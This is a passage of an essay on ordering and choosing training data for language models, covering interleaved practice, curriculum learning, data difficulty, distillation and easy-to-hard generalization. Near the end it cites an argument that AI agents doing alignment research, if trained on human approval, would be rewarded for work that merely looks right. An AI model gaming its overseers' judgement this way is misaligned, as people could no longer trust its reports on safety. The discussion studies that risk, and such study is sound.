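Cui and Sachan's way of measuring the zone has another problem. They used the correct answer to choose the examples, and some of the candidates had answers similar to it. For a mathematics problem, such examples might show a useful method. But EZStance has only three possible answers, so if the correct one is "against", the prompt could contain eight examples labelled "against". A model that then answers "against" may be copying the pattern without understanding the text. This could explain why the EZStance questions that models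 did worst on alone tended to gain most from examples. On GSM8K, where copying helps less, there was a weak to moderate relationship in the opposite direction.

### What is lost without the helper

The girl with the coin noticed the boy's particular mistake, corrected it, and then let him count. Examples in a prompt can't be adapted to a model's mistakes in this way, because the developer picks them before the model answers. A developer can still use examples to measure something that a score alone doesn't, and this can change what the developer should do with alignment data.

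Suppose a developer wants a model to give candid feedback on cover letters. One letter never mentions the job, and the model points this out in one of eight replies. When the prompt includes a frank review of a different letter, the model points it out in six of eight. Another letter claims a certificate that its issuer abolished years ago, and the model notices this in one of eight replies, with or without the frank review. A developer who looked only at pass rates without the review would treat the two letters alike.

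The model can already give the right reply to the letter that never mentions the job, but it seldom does. The developer can keep the six good replies, remove the frank review from the prompt, and train the model to give those replies without it, much as a tutor withdraws help once a child can manage. In the certificate case, the model lacks a fact, and training it on a reply that mentions the abolition might mostly teach it to dispute qualifications it doesn't recognize. The developer could instead put the fact in the prompt or leave the letter out of the training data.

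Wood suggests also finding manageable problems by looking for what a learner has just begun to recognize but cannot yet produce. A developer could show the model a candid reply and a flattering one and ask which is better. If it reliably picks the candid reply but rarely writes one, it is probably ready to learn from such examples.

Both checks should also include some good cover letters. A model that has just read a harsh review may criticize everything, and a model that has learned to pick the harsher reply will seem perceptive if every letter is bad. The developer should count the help as successful only if the model also recognizes when a letter needs no changes.

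These two papers tested models on new questions from the same datasets, so a different test is needed for Vygotsky's claim that learning leads to wider development. A developer could train one copy of a model on cover letters in its zone and another on letters outside it, until both were equally candid about new letters. The developer could then have both copies review business plans, or reply to users who hope a symptom is nothing serious. If training in the zone has the kind of effect that Vygotsky described in children, the first copy should be more candid than the second on these other tasks.

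## The order of practice: mixed, blocked, and easy to hard

A teacher with thirty problems at the right level still has to put them in order. If they cover three topics, she can set ten on each topic in turn, which psychologists call blocked practice, or shuffle all thirty, which they call interleaved or mixed practice. She can also start with the easiest problems and work up. Developers face the same choices with training data. Mixing is on the Bjorks' list of desirable difficulties, and it is usually necessary for training neural networks too, though largely for a different reason.

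### Mixed practice in mathematics

When a page has ten problems about the median, students know which method to use before they read the questions. If a problem about the mean comes after one about the median, they have to choose the method themselves, as they would in an exam.

Douglas Rohrer and colleagues randomly assigned 54 seventh-grade classes in Florida, with 787 students and 14 teachers, to mostly mixed or mostly blocked practice. IES's *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, a summary from the research arm of the US Department of Education, describes the design. Both groups worked on the same problems over about four months, did a review assignment, and took a surprise test a month later. The mixed group scored 61% and the blocked group 38% (d = 0.83). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the mixed group outscored about 80% of the blocked group.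 What Works Clearinghouse's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2020), a government review, found that the trial met its standards without reservations.

A larger replication has so far found a much smaller effect. Matlen's *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2026) gives preliminary results for 813 students in 51 classes across eight school districts. Students practiced on an online platform for a full year and took the test four weeks later. Mixed practice was ahead by only g = 0.18, far below 0.83 and just short of statistical significance. A third group of students has yet to be added, so the figure may change.

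Neither trial can show that mixing itself caused the benefit. Shuffling problems also spreads each kind over more days, so students with mixed practice got spaced practice as well.

Few teachers expect mixing (interleaving) to help. Firth (2020), in *Memory and Metacognition in Classroom Learning*, described classroom situations to student teachers and working teachers and asked which of two approaches would lead to better results. While 49% favoured spacing and 30% favoured retrieval practice, only 4% favoured interleaving. The working teachers judged less accurately than the student teachers.

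### Materials that suit mixing and materials that don't

*Similarity matters* (Brunmair and Richter, 2019) combined 238 effect sizes from 59 papers in which people learned categories from examples. In a typical experiment, people saw six landscapes by each of 12 painters, for three seconds each. For half of the painters, the six landscapes came one after another, and for the other half they came mixed with other painters' work. People then had to name the painter of each new landscape they were shown, and did better with the painters whose work had been mixed.

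The average benefit of mixing across all the studies was g = 0.42, but it depended heavily on the material:

| Material | g in favour of mixing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.77 |
| Photographs, for example of birds | 0.35 | 0.16 to 0.55 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.57 |
| Words | −0.39 | −0.64 to −0.14 |

There was no clear effect in either direction for explanatory texts. Correcting for publication bias lowered the overall average to 0.29, although separate analyses found signs of such bias only in studies with artificial pictures. Few studies used words, and some of those had unusual tasks, such as working out the rules of French pronunciation from examples. Brunmair and Richter warn that the negative result may be due to the task rather than the words.

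The main explanation is that people attend to differences when consecutive paintings are by different artists and to similarities when they are by the same artist. Mixing should therefore help most when the categories are easy to confuse, and the benefit did grow as the categories became more similar. The benefit was also larger when members of the same category differed more from each other. Brunmair and Richter count this as support for the theory too, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that blocks help people find what varied examples have in common.

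If mixing helps because learners compare neighbouring items, a pause between items should weaken the effect. In studies that tested this, mixing had a benefit of 0.73 when one item immediately followed another and 0.22 when there was a gap, which was too small to distinguish from zero. So spacing alone doesn't explain the benefit of mixing, at least for pictures.

The delay before the final test matters less for mixed practice than for practice tests. Rereading produces better results than practice tests after five minutes but worse results after a week, whereas Brunmair and Richter found no sign that the benefit of mixing depended on the delay. *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning* (2025) reviews experiments with delays of a day or more and reaches a similar conclusion. In one of them, students who had mixed practice on graphs and slopes outscored those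 who had blocked practice by about as much after 30 days as after one day.

### The argument about sport

In 1966, the psychologist William Battig reported from research on verbal learning that mixed practice hinders people at first but helps them later. Researchers who study movement then took up the idea. In a classic experiment by Shea and Morgan, people learned to knock down small barriers in three different sequences. Those who practised one sequence at a time were faster during practice but slower on a later test that mixed the sequences.

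Two research teams now disagree about whether this holds outside the laboratory. *High contextual interference improves retention in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) combined 54 studies and found a medium benefit of random over blocked practice on tests at least a day later. It found almost no benefit in applied settings, such as sports lessons, or in people under 18. The companion review, *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning*, found the same pattern for new movements, with an effect of 0.75 in laboratories and a statistically non-significant 0.34 in applied settings.

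Ammar, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Contextual Interference*, defend their earlier reviews, which looked mainly at sport and physical education. Random practice did better on only 19 of 84 measures of retention and 6 of 36 measures of transfer, and most of the rest showed no difference. The average effects favoured random practice by 0.16 for retention and 0.24 for transfer, again too small to rule out chance.

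Czyż and colleagues had dismissed the first of those reviews as unreliable, partly because of the databases it searched. Ammar and colleagues reply that their critics didn't check whether the groups in each study were equally skilled at the start. The two teams' averages for applied settings are fairly close, and they disagree mostly about how general a conclusion the laboratory results support. Their sharpest disagreement is about older adults, for whom Czyż and colleagues found a large benefit of random practice and Ammar and colleagues found an almost as large benefit of blocked practice, so nobody can say much about that group yet.

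### Why blocks make a network forget

People sometimes learn better from blocked practice, and in one well-known task a simple network instead learns better from mixed practice. In this task, people learned which trees would grow in each of two gardens. In the north garden, growth depended on how leafy a tree was, and in the south garden on how many branches it had. People saw a picture of the garden before each tree. Those who trained on one garden at a time did better on a mixed test than those who trained on both together.

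In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023) gave a small network a simplified version of this task, in which a blob's horizontal position mattered in one context and its vertical position in the other. The network soon got everything right with mixed training. With blocked training, it learned the first rule, then the second, and afterwards applied the second rule in both contexts.

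The network's inputs included a signal for the context, but that signal never changes within a block, so the network can reduce its loss to zero without using it. Only mixed training includes cases where the same blob needs different answers in different contexts, so the network has to use the signal. After mixed training, about a fifth of the network's internal units responded to the relevant feature in just one of the two contexts, compared with none after blocked training.

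Flesch and colleagues made a network behave more like people by changing it in two ways. They let some of the context signal carry over from one trial to the next, which causes confusion when the context keeps switching. They also strengthened connections between units that were active together, which kept the two tasks separate in the network and protected the first from interference by the second. The network is a model of what might happen in the brain, and its fit to people's choices doesn't prove that the brain works this way.

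Suppose a company wants one model to give schoolchildren hints with their homework but give adult programmers complete answers. An instruction at the start of each conversation identifies the kind of user. If the company trains the model on all the homework examples and then on all the programming ones, the model can do well on each block without using the instruction, and may then give children complete answers. If the company mixes the examples, the model can't do well without using the instruction, especially if some questions appear for both kinds of user.

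### One network, two ways of learning

The best order may be different for in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from its prompt. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) compared in-context learning with in-weight learning in one experiment.

They started from a study in which people sorted lines into two categories. When a simple rule separated the categories, people learned better from blocked practice (d = 0.47). When the category depended on a combination of two features, they learned better from mixed practice (d = 0.33).

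The version for networks had 64 items, one for each combination of eight lengths and eight orientations. In the rule-like condition, only one of these features mattered. For example, short lines might belong to category A and long ones to B. In the rotated condition, the researchers turned the boundary between the categories by 45 degrees, so the network needed both features. They trained the network on 32 items, 16 from each category, and tested it on the other 32. In both conditions, the training items came either in blocks, with one whole category before the other, or in random order.

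| How the network could learn | Rule-like categories | Rotated categories |
|---|---|---|
| By changing its weights only | Mixed order better | Mixed order better |
| From examples in its input only | Blocked order better | Poor results |
| Both ways | Blocked order better | Mixed order better |

The top row shows results for a network that started with random weights. As it trained on category B, its accuracy on category A collapsed, which is a very plain case of catastrophic forgetting. When every correct answer in a block is B, the easiest way to lower the loss is to make B more likely for every input.

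For the other two rows, Russin and colleagues first trained the network on many other sorting tasks, with the examples for each task in its input. This taught the network to learn new tasks from examples, which researchers call metalearning. It could then solve new rule-like tasks with its weights frozen, and it did better when the examples came in blocks.

When the researchers also let the weights change, each kind of learning took over where it worked best. An earlier version of the paper, *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024), shows the process in more detail. With blocked, rule-like examples, the network was almost perfect at once, so there was little error to correct and its weights hardly changed. On the rotated task, it couldn't work out the answer from the examples in its input, so its errors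 were larger, its weights changed more, and blocked training again caused forgetting.

In the metalearning stage, the network learned to learn from the kind of sequence it usually saw, and its practice tasks were blocked and rule-like. Further experiments confirmed that these tasks determined whether the advantage for blocks appeared, so the result does not show that in-context learning naturally works better with blocks.

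Ordinary language models also did better with blocked examples, without special training. Russin and colleagues tested Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on a task in which coloured animals have places on a five-by-five grid. The colour might set the column and the animal the row. The prompt gave the places of nine of the 25 combinations, and the models had to work out the rest. Both models did better when the nine examples came in blocks. People did too in an earlier study, where 47 of 58 worked out new combinations after blocked examples, compared with 36 of 60 after mixed ones. Russin and colleagues suspect that the effect in models comes from training on human writing, which tends to keep related examples together. Both models are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to order.

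The people who sorted lines had to discover a rule, whereas students in school have usually met each method in an earlier lesson, as they did in Matlen's study, and practice teaches them when to use it. This difference may explain why people learn simple rules better from blocks but the mathematics trials favored mixed practice, even though the methods for finding a mean and a median are also rules. A teacher might sensibly compromise by introducing a method with a short block and then mixing the practice.

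### A desirable difficulty in a network

Russin and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to testing desirable difficulties in a network. As the network learned the task, they randomly hid some of the examples in its input. Hiding more examples led to more mistakes and slower learning. But it also improved the network's recall when they later tested it on the training items with no examples in the input, because the network had needed to store in its weights what it could otherwise have taken from the input.

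The difficulty worked here because it produced errors, and errors change the weights. Suppose a developer puts a page of guidelines about medical honesty in every training prompt. If the model already follows the guidelines when they are in the prompt, the loss on honest replies is low and the weights barely change. The model may then return to its earlier behaviour when the guidelines are removed. If the developer leaves the page out of most of the training prompts but keeps the same honest replies, the loss will be higher and the weights will change more. The developer would need to test the model without the guidelines, since a test that included them would favour the easier training.

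Despite this benefit, the networks with less access to the examples were worse at working out new tasks from their input. A developer wants a model that is honest without a reminder and can also follow an unusual instruction the first time it appears.

### Starting with easy examples

The idea of training networks on easy examples first goes back to Jeffrey Elman's *Learning and Development in Neural Networks* (1993). Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. In a sentence like "dogs that chase the cat bark", the network must match "bark" to "dogs" rather than "cat". The network failed when it trained on the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones.

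Elman also got the network to succeed by training it on the full range of sentences throughout but wiping its memory every few words at first, then at longer intervals. This suggested that young children's limited memory might help them learn language. But in 1999, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut trained similar networks and found that starting with simple sentences gave no advantage and could even do harm.

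Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave the method its modern name in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). They trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, and it did best when it spent the first half of its training on an easier set of squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Because that network had seen more kinds of picture than one trained only on the harder set, they also trained a network on both sets together. It did worse than the network that saw the easy shapes first, which is fairly good evidence that the order mattered. In another experiment, they trained a language model on text containing only the 5,000 most common words, then widened the vocabulary in steps, and found a small improvement.

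The broadest test came from Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur in *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021). They trained image classifiers with thousands of different orderings, some from easy to hard, some from hard to easy, and some random. In the random orderings, the pool of examples still grew over time, as it does in most curricula. On standard datasets, random order did as well as the others or better, and any small benefit from a curriculum seemed to come from the growing pool. Easy-first training did help when training time was short or many labels were wrong.

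### Order and omission

The growing pool matters because it changes how often the network sees each example, as well as when. Suppose a developer sorts the data from easy to hard, begins with the easiest fifth, and widens the pool steadily until it covers everything at the very end. Let u be an example's place in the ranking, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. If every batch is a random draw from the current pool, the number of times the model trains on an example, compared with ordinary shuffling, is

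$$n(u)=\frac{\ln(1/u)}{0.8}\quad\text{for } u>0.2$$

and about 2.0 for everything in the easiest fifth. For an example nine-tenths of the way up the ranking, it is only 0.13. The model therefore trains on the easiest examples about 15 times as often as on that one, and hardly sees the very hardest.

A developer who compares this schedule with shuffled data changes both the order of the examples and how many hard ones the model sees. If the scheduled model is more honest, the order may have helped, or the hard examples may have been bad and the model may have benefited from seeing fewer of them. Seeing fewer bad examples could also explain why easy-first training helps when labels are wrong. An example with a wrong label tends to look hard because it conflicts with the rest of the data, so an easy-first schedule partly removes it. Cui and Sachan's fine-tuning experiment had a similar problem,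 since it repeated the earliest group of questions most often.

To separate the effect of the order from the effect of the mix, the developer could count how often each example appears in the schedule, then train a second model on exactly those copies in random order. Any difference between the two models comes from the order. Comparing the second model with a third, trained on every example equally often in random order, would show the effect of changing the mix.

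### Ordering the data in pretraining

Developers usually lower the learning rate as a language model's pretraining goes on, so an example near the end moves the weights less than the same example would near the start. If the rate falls in a straight line to zero, the first tenth of the data gets 19% of the total step size and the last tenth gets 1%. A curriculum that saves the best or hardest text for last therefore trains on it with the smallest steps.

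In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (2025), Kairong Luo and colleagues sorted training text from low to high quality. With a constant learning rate, this order clearly beat random order. With the usual falling rate, most of the advantage disappeared, and the same problem applies to text sorted from easy to hard. They recovered the advantage by lowering the rate less and averaging the weights from several late points in training. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, this raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over random order.

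*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), by Yang Zhang and colleagues, sorted text by difficulty, using measures such as readability and how well the text compresses. Models trained on the sorted text needed 18 to 45% fewer steps to match the performance reached with random order. Using the easy-first order only as a warm-up, before switching to shuffled data, gave a lasting gain of up to 3.5%. It is unclear whether difficulty explains these results. In *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, readability was almost unrelated to how hard examples were for models, though that study tested fine-tuning on short sentences.

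These results are more favourable than those from 2021, but the gains are modest and concern general ability. They give no direct evidence about how to order examples that teach a model to be honest or to refuse a dangerous request.

### When to introduce safety data

Developers usually start shaping a model's behaviour after pretraining. By then the model has learned from a great deal of text in which people lie, threaten and give dangerous advice, and further training has to suppress habits the model has already formed. The alternative is to shape behaviour from the start of pretraining.

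Tomasz Korbak and colleagues compared these options in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). In their most successful method, an automatic scorer labeled each passage of the pretraining text as good or bad. The model still learned from the bad passages, but it learned to associate them with the bad label, and developers could then use the good label to request good text. Models trained this way from the start produced much less undesirable text than models that received the same kind of feedback only after ordinary pretraining.

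In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Dylan Sam and colleagues compared starting safety interventions, such as rewriting harmful text into safer versions, at the outset of pretraining, after 20% of it and after 60%. Starting early made the models easier to steer towards safe answers and left a clearer internal separation between safe and harmful material. The starting point mattered most after the models had been fine-tuned further on harmless data, so measuring safety only at the end of pretraining would have underestimated the effect of timing.

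But starting early also means using more safety data. If the interventions begin after 60% of pretraining, they can affect at most 40% of the text, compared with all of it if they begin at the start. The amount alone can make a large difference. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents about AI systems that behave well cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, without any special ordering.

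To measure the effect of timing, a developer could train several models on the same 100,000 safety documents. One would get them all in the first fifth of pretraining, another in the last fifth, and another spread evenly throughout. The learning rate would have to stay constant, or the late documents would produce smaller updates. The developer would test the models before and after fine-tuning them on something unrelated. The results on forgetting suggest that the model with only early documents would lose much of what it learned from them, because four-fifths of pretraining would follow. Spreading the documents out would protect against that, and would also keep safe and harmful material close enough together for the model to learn the difference.

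## Fine-tuning on easy and hard demonstrations

Developers have to decide how hard the training examples should be, whatever order they come in. For supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce answers it did not write, the published advice conflicts. Some teams discard every problem the model can already solve, while others look for answers close to what it would have written anyway. Liu, Chen and colleagues found in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) that the best difficulty depends on how many examples there are, which offers a way to reconcile much of this advice.

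### More data, harder examples

Liu and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the length of its example solution in tokens. This is crude, but a much larger model did fail more often on problems with longer solutions. They first split three datasets into thirds and trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on each third. These are the percentages it then got right on a mathematics test (first two rows) or a general knowledge test (last row):

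| Dataset | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math (94,000 examples) | 61.1 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenMath (200,000 examples) | 71.7 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience (200,000 examples) | 53.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |

The main experiment used seven levels of difficulty, measured by solution length, from under 1,000 tokens to 16,000–20,000, and eight amounts of data, from 1,000 to 128,000 examples. For a given amount of data, accuracy rose with difficulty, peaked, and then fell. The peak moved towards harder problems as the amount of data grew. Adding easy examples stopped helping sooner than adding hard ones, and a model with 7 billion parameters benefited from a wider range of difficulties than one with 1.5 billion.

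The pattern was the same when they measured difficulty by the model's loss. With little data, the best examples had a loss of 0.6 to 0.8 per token, or a typical probability of about one half per token. With more data, the best range was 1.2 to 1.4, or a probability of about 0.27. They also sorted problems by how often a 72-billion-parameter model failed them. With more data, the best failure rate rose from under 25% to between 25% and 50%, so the large model still usually solved the best problems.

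To find out why, Liu and colleagues used artificial arithmetic problems that require a known number of operations. They trained a model on problems with 2 to 8 operations, then fine-tuned copies of it on problems with exactly 6, 10 or 14. Fine-tuning on easy problems made the model better at easy problems but worse at hard ones. Fine-tuning on a few thousand very hard problems made it worse at every level of difficulty, including on problems it could solve before. With more data, fine-tuning on hard problems began to improve its results on them.

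They explain this with an inequality from learning theory:

$$L_{\text{test}}\;\le\;L_{\text{train}}+C\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)+\tfrac{5}{2}\ln n+8}{2n-1}}+C\,d$$

- L_train is the average loss on the n training examples, and L_test is the expected loss on the test problems.
- K is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far fine-tuning moved the model's weights.
- d is the distance between the training problems and the test problems, from 0 if they come from the same distribution to 1 if they have nothing in common.
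- C is the largest possible loss, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The square root shrinks as n grows, but d stays the same. Ignoring constants, the two penalties are √(K/n) and d. In an invented case, easy examples have K = 100 and d = 0.30, and hard ones have K = 900 and d = 0.05. With 1,000 examples, the penalties add up to 0.62 for the easy set and 1.00 for the hard one. With 100,000 examples, they add up to 0.33 and 0.14. Above 6,400 examples, the hard set has the lower total.

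Liu and colleagues interpret hard examples as needing a larger K, because a model has to change more to fit what it knows less about, but the inequality doesn't prove this. They also have no efficient way to find the best difficulty for a real dataset.

I would be cautious about the word "budget" here, because it refers to a number of examples, not tokens. A set of 16,000-token solutions contains at least sixteen times as much text as the same number of solutions under 1,000 tokens. A developer who pays for computing time or writers' hours could afford many more easy examples than hard ones, so the best difficulty for a given sum of money may be lower than these results suggest. The results are also evidence against any fixed difficulty target, such as the 50% success rate that Yang and colleagues aim for with ZPD Detector.

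Another option, dynamic fine-tuning, keeps the hard examples but weakens their effect. It multiplies the usual push on each token, 1 − p, by the token's current probability, p. The result, p(1 − p), is the formula that ZPD Detector applies to whole questions. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the push falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. On the artificial problems, dynamic fine-tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning when the problems were too hard for the amount of data, and worse once there was plenty of data.

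### Answers that contain unknown facts

A model may be able to work out a long solution from the question, but not who carved a particular statue. Suppose a museum curator writes example replies for a visitor guide, and one of them names the sculptor of an obscure bust. If the model never saw that name in pretraining, it might learn the fact, but it might also learn that it should answer questions about statues by naming somebody.

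Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this worry in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They gave PaLM 2-S, a Google model, short factual questions such as "What is the capital of Toledo District?" To find out what the model already knew, they put each question in ten different prompts. For each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which made 170 answers per question. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

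They then trained copies of the model on question sets of equal size, each from a single category. They recorded accuracy when it peaked on separate questions, usually after five to ten passes through the data, and again after 50 passes.

| How often the model already gave the right answer | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts after 50 passes |
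|---|---|---|---|
| As its most likely answer in every prompt | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| As its most likely answer in some prompts | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Never | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions it had always answered correctly before. Training on half-known facts worked best. Accuracy on half-known facts was 70% after that training, compared with 60% after training only on fully known facts.

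Unknown facts did little harm at first because the model was slow to learn them. At the best stopping point it had learned most of the known examples in a mixed set and few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones made almost no difference. The harm came as it learned them. Across all the mixed sets, this equation fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here k is the share of the dataset that consists of known facts the model has learned, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half of the dataset consists of unknown facts and the model eventually learns it all, accuracy falls by about four points. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question not in the training data.

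Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Out of every 100 test questions, a model trained on the original half-and-half dataset got 43 right and 57 wrong. After the replacement, it answered about 59, getting about 36 right and 22 wrong. Most museums would probably accept losing about seven correct answers to avoid about 35 false ones. Training for longer also stopped reducing accuracy on the questions the model answered.

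This last experiment measured whether a model declines to answer, while the others measured knowledge and used wrong answers as a stand-in for invented ones. The labels also suit only the model the researchers tested, because a different model may know the sculptor. The same example would then teach that model to deny something it knows.

Later work supports the link and suggests a further cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a study from the same year in which newly learned answers became much more probable even in unrelated contexts. Gekhman and colleagues had suggested that the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge. A developer could look at the wrong answers to see which is happening. The museum guide should invent many different sculptors if it has learned the habit, but should repeat the name from the curator's example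 under other statues if that name has become too probable. Most of this evidence comes from short questions that a model answers from memory, and Gekhman and colleagues caution that their advice still needs testing on longer replies, which most alignment examples contain.

### Reasoning from a much stronger model

Developers often train a smaller model on example answers written by a stronger one, a practice called distillation. The smaller model, or student, may have learned every fact in an answer and still be unable to reproduce the reasoning.

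Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten student models on solutions to 7,500 competition problems. They compared long solutions, in which the teacher model checks and revises its work, with short ones from another model of the same size. Separately, they compared a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for the six students from the Qwen2.5 family.

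| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions, and larger ones learned more from long solutions. The four Llama students followed the same pattern. Training on one long solution for every four short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's average to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone. Some of these differences depend on only a few problems. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, and the same Qwen student solved one of them after training on long solutions and three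 after training on short ones. That difference of two problems accounts for 1.3 of the 3.1 points between its averages.

The amount of data also matters. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine models on between 8,000 and 220,000 long solutions. With 8,000, accuracy fell across all the model families and sizes. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped from 50% to 45%, but rose well above its starting accuracy with 16,000 examples and reached 66% with 32,000. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model needed 32,000 to improve even slightly on its starting accuracy. Gemma-3-1B fell from 24% to about 6%, and recovered only to 15% with all 220,000 examples. Li and colleagues' 7,500 problems were therefore close to the worst amount for training on long solutions.

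Luo and colleagues think the models picked up the style of the long solutions before the skill. After training on 8,000 examples, the share of answers in which Qwen reconsidered something rose from under 5% to about 75%. On simple arithmetic, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600 while its accuracy fell by 30%. An answer with more steps gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that the model never corrects, a 20-step answer is right 82% of the time and a 120-step answer only 30%.

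In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated Li and colleagues' experiments and also tested the students before any training. Most students did worse after training than before, so the original comparisons had mostly shown which solutions did less damage. Kajitsuka and colleagues also found that a remedy from earlier work had seemed to help largely because its settings produced fewer updates to the weights.

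They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers far outperformed the students. They trained students on every problem their teacher solved, whereas Li and colleagues had kept only the problems that both teachers solved. Training now usually helped. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, the smallest students still tended to do better with the smaller teacher on 8 of the 11 tasks where training worked. They tended to do better with short solutions than with long ones on only 2 of 10. When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's, mainly because they had more correct examples to learn from. Most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task.

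So small students can learn from strong teachers, but giving them a few thousand long solutions to problems they already handle fairly well is risky. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) reviews newer experiments with blended teachers, in which students typically did best with an intermediate blend. Long solutions also produced larger gradients in those experiments, so they had more influence on the students' weights.

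These studies scored mathematics and reasoning puzzles, but their models picked up the style of the demonstrations more readily than the skill, and the same could happen with alignment data. For example, a shop might train a small model on a strong model's long deliberations about which refund requests are honest. The small model could quickly learn to write "On the other hand, the customer may be telling the truth" without judging the requests any better. Readers would probably still find the longer replies more thoughtful. The shop should score the decisions separately from the explanations and compare them with the decisions the model made before training.

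### From cases people can label to cases they can't

People can't always write or recognize a good answer to a hard case. Even experts get many specialized physics questions wrong. If training on easy cases carried over to hard ones, developers could collect only examples they can check.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the safety of future systems may depend on this. They expect AI agents to do a growing share of alignment research, including tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety. Training on human approval would then reward work that merely looks right. One alternative is to train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on what they learn carrying over to the harder ones. Developers would have to predict whether it will carry over,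 because they can't directly score the hard tasks.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They tested models on hard questions after giving them easy examples, hard examples or none, and calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{easy}-\text{none}}{\text{hard}-\text{none}}$$

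If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples provide 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do. This share was usually between 70% and 100% on school and college science, trivia and mathematics word problems. It was smaller when the examples and the test questions were further apart in difficulty. On college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

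Hase and colleagues think that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, so their difficulty matters less. They used only about ten examples in a prompt, or 160 for fine-tuning, which is too few to teach much science. In one experiment, mislabelling 10% of the easy examples and 20% of the hard ones made the easy ones the better choice even for hard questions. The ratio of the gain from easy examples to the gain from hard ones can mislead when both gains are small. If hard examples raise a score from 50% to 52%, easy ones that raise it to 51.5% recover 75% of a gain of only two percentage points.

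Skill at judging answers may carry over from easy problems to hard ones better than skill at producing them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, divided competition mathematics into easy problems (levels 1 to 3) and hard ones (levels 4 and 5). On a test that covered all five levels, a 34-billion-parameter model got 32.2% right after fine-tuning on easy problems and 35.4% after fine-tuning on both easy and hard ones. They also trained a second model to judge solutions, using only easy problems. When it helped choose among 1,024 attempts at each test problem, accuracy reached 52.5%, compared with 43 to 46% for simple majority votes among 256 attempts.

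*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* is much less encouraging. It sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, based on how well thousands of models had answered them. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less on more distant ones, where some models did worse than without fine-tuning. A model trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, did well on the next few levels but much less well on the harder half. Training on the hardest questions often failed to help with easy ones, and on one set of reasoning tasks it made the models worse at the easy questions.

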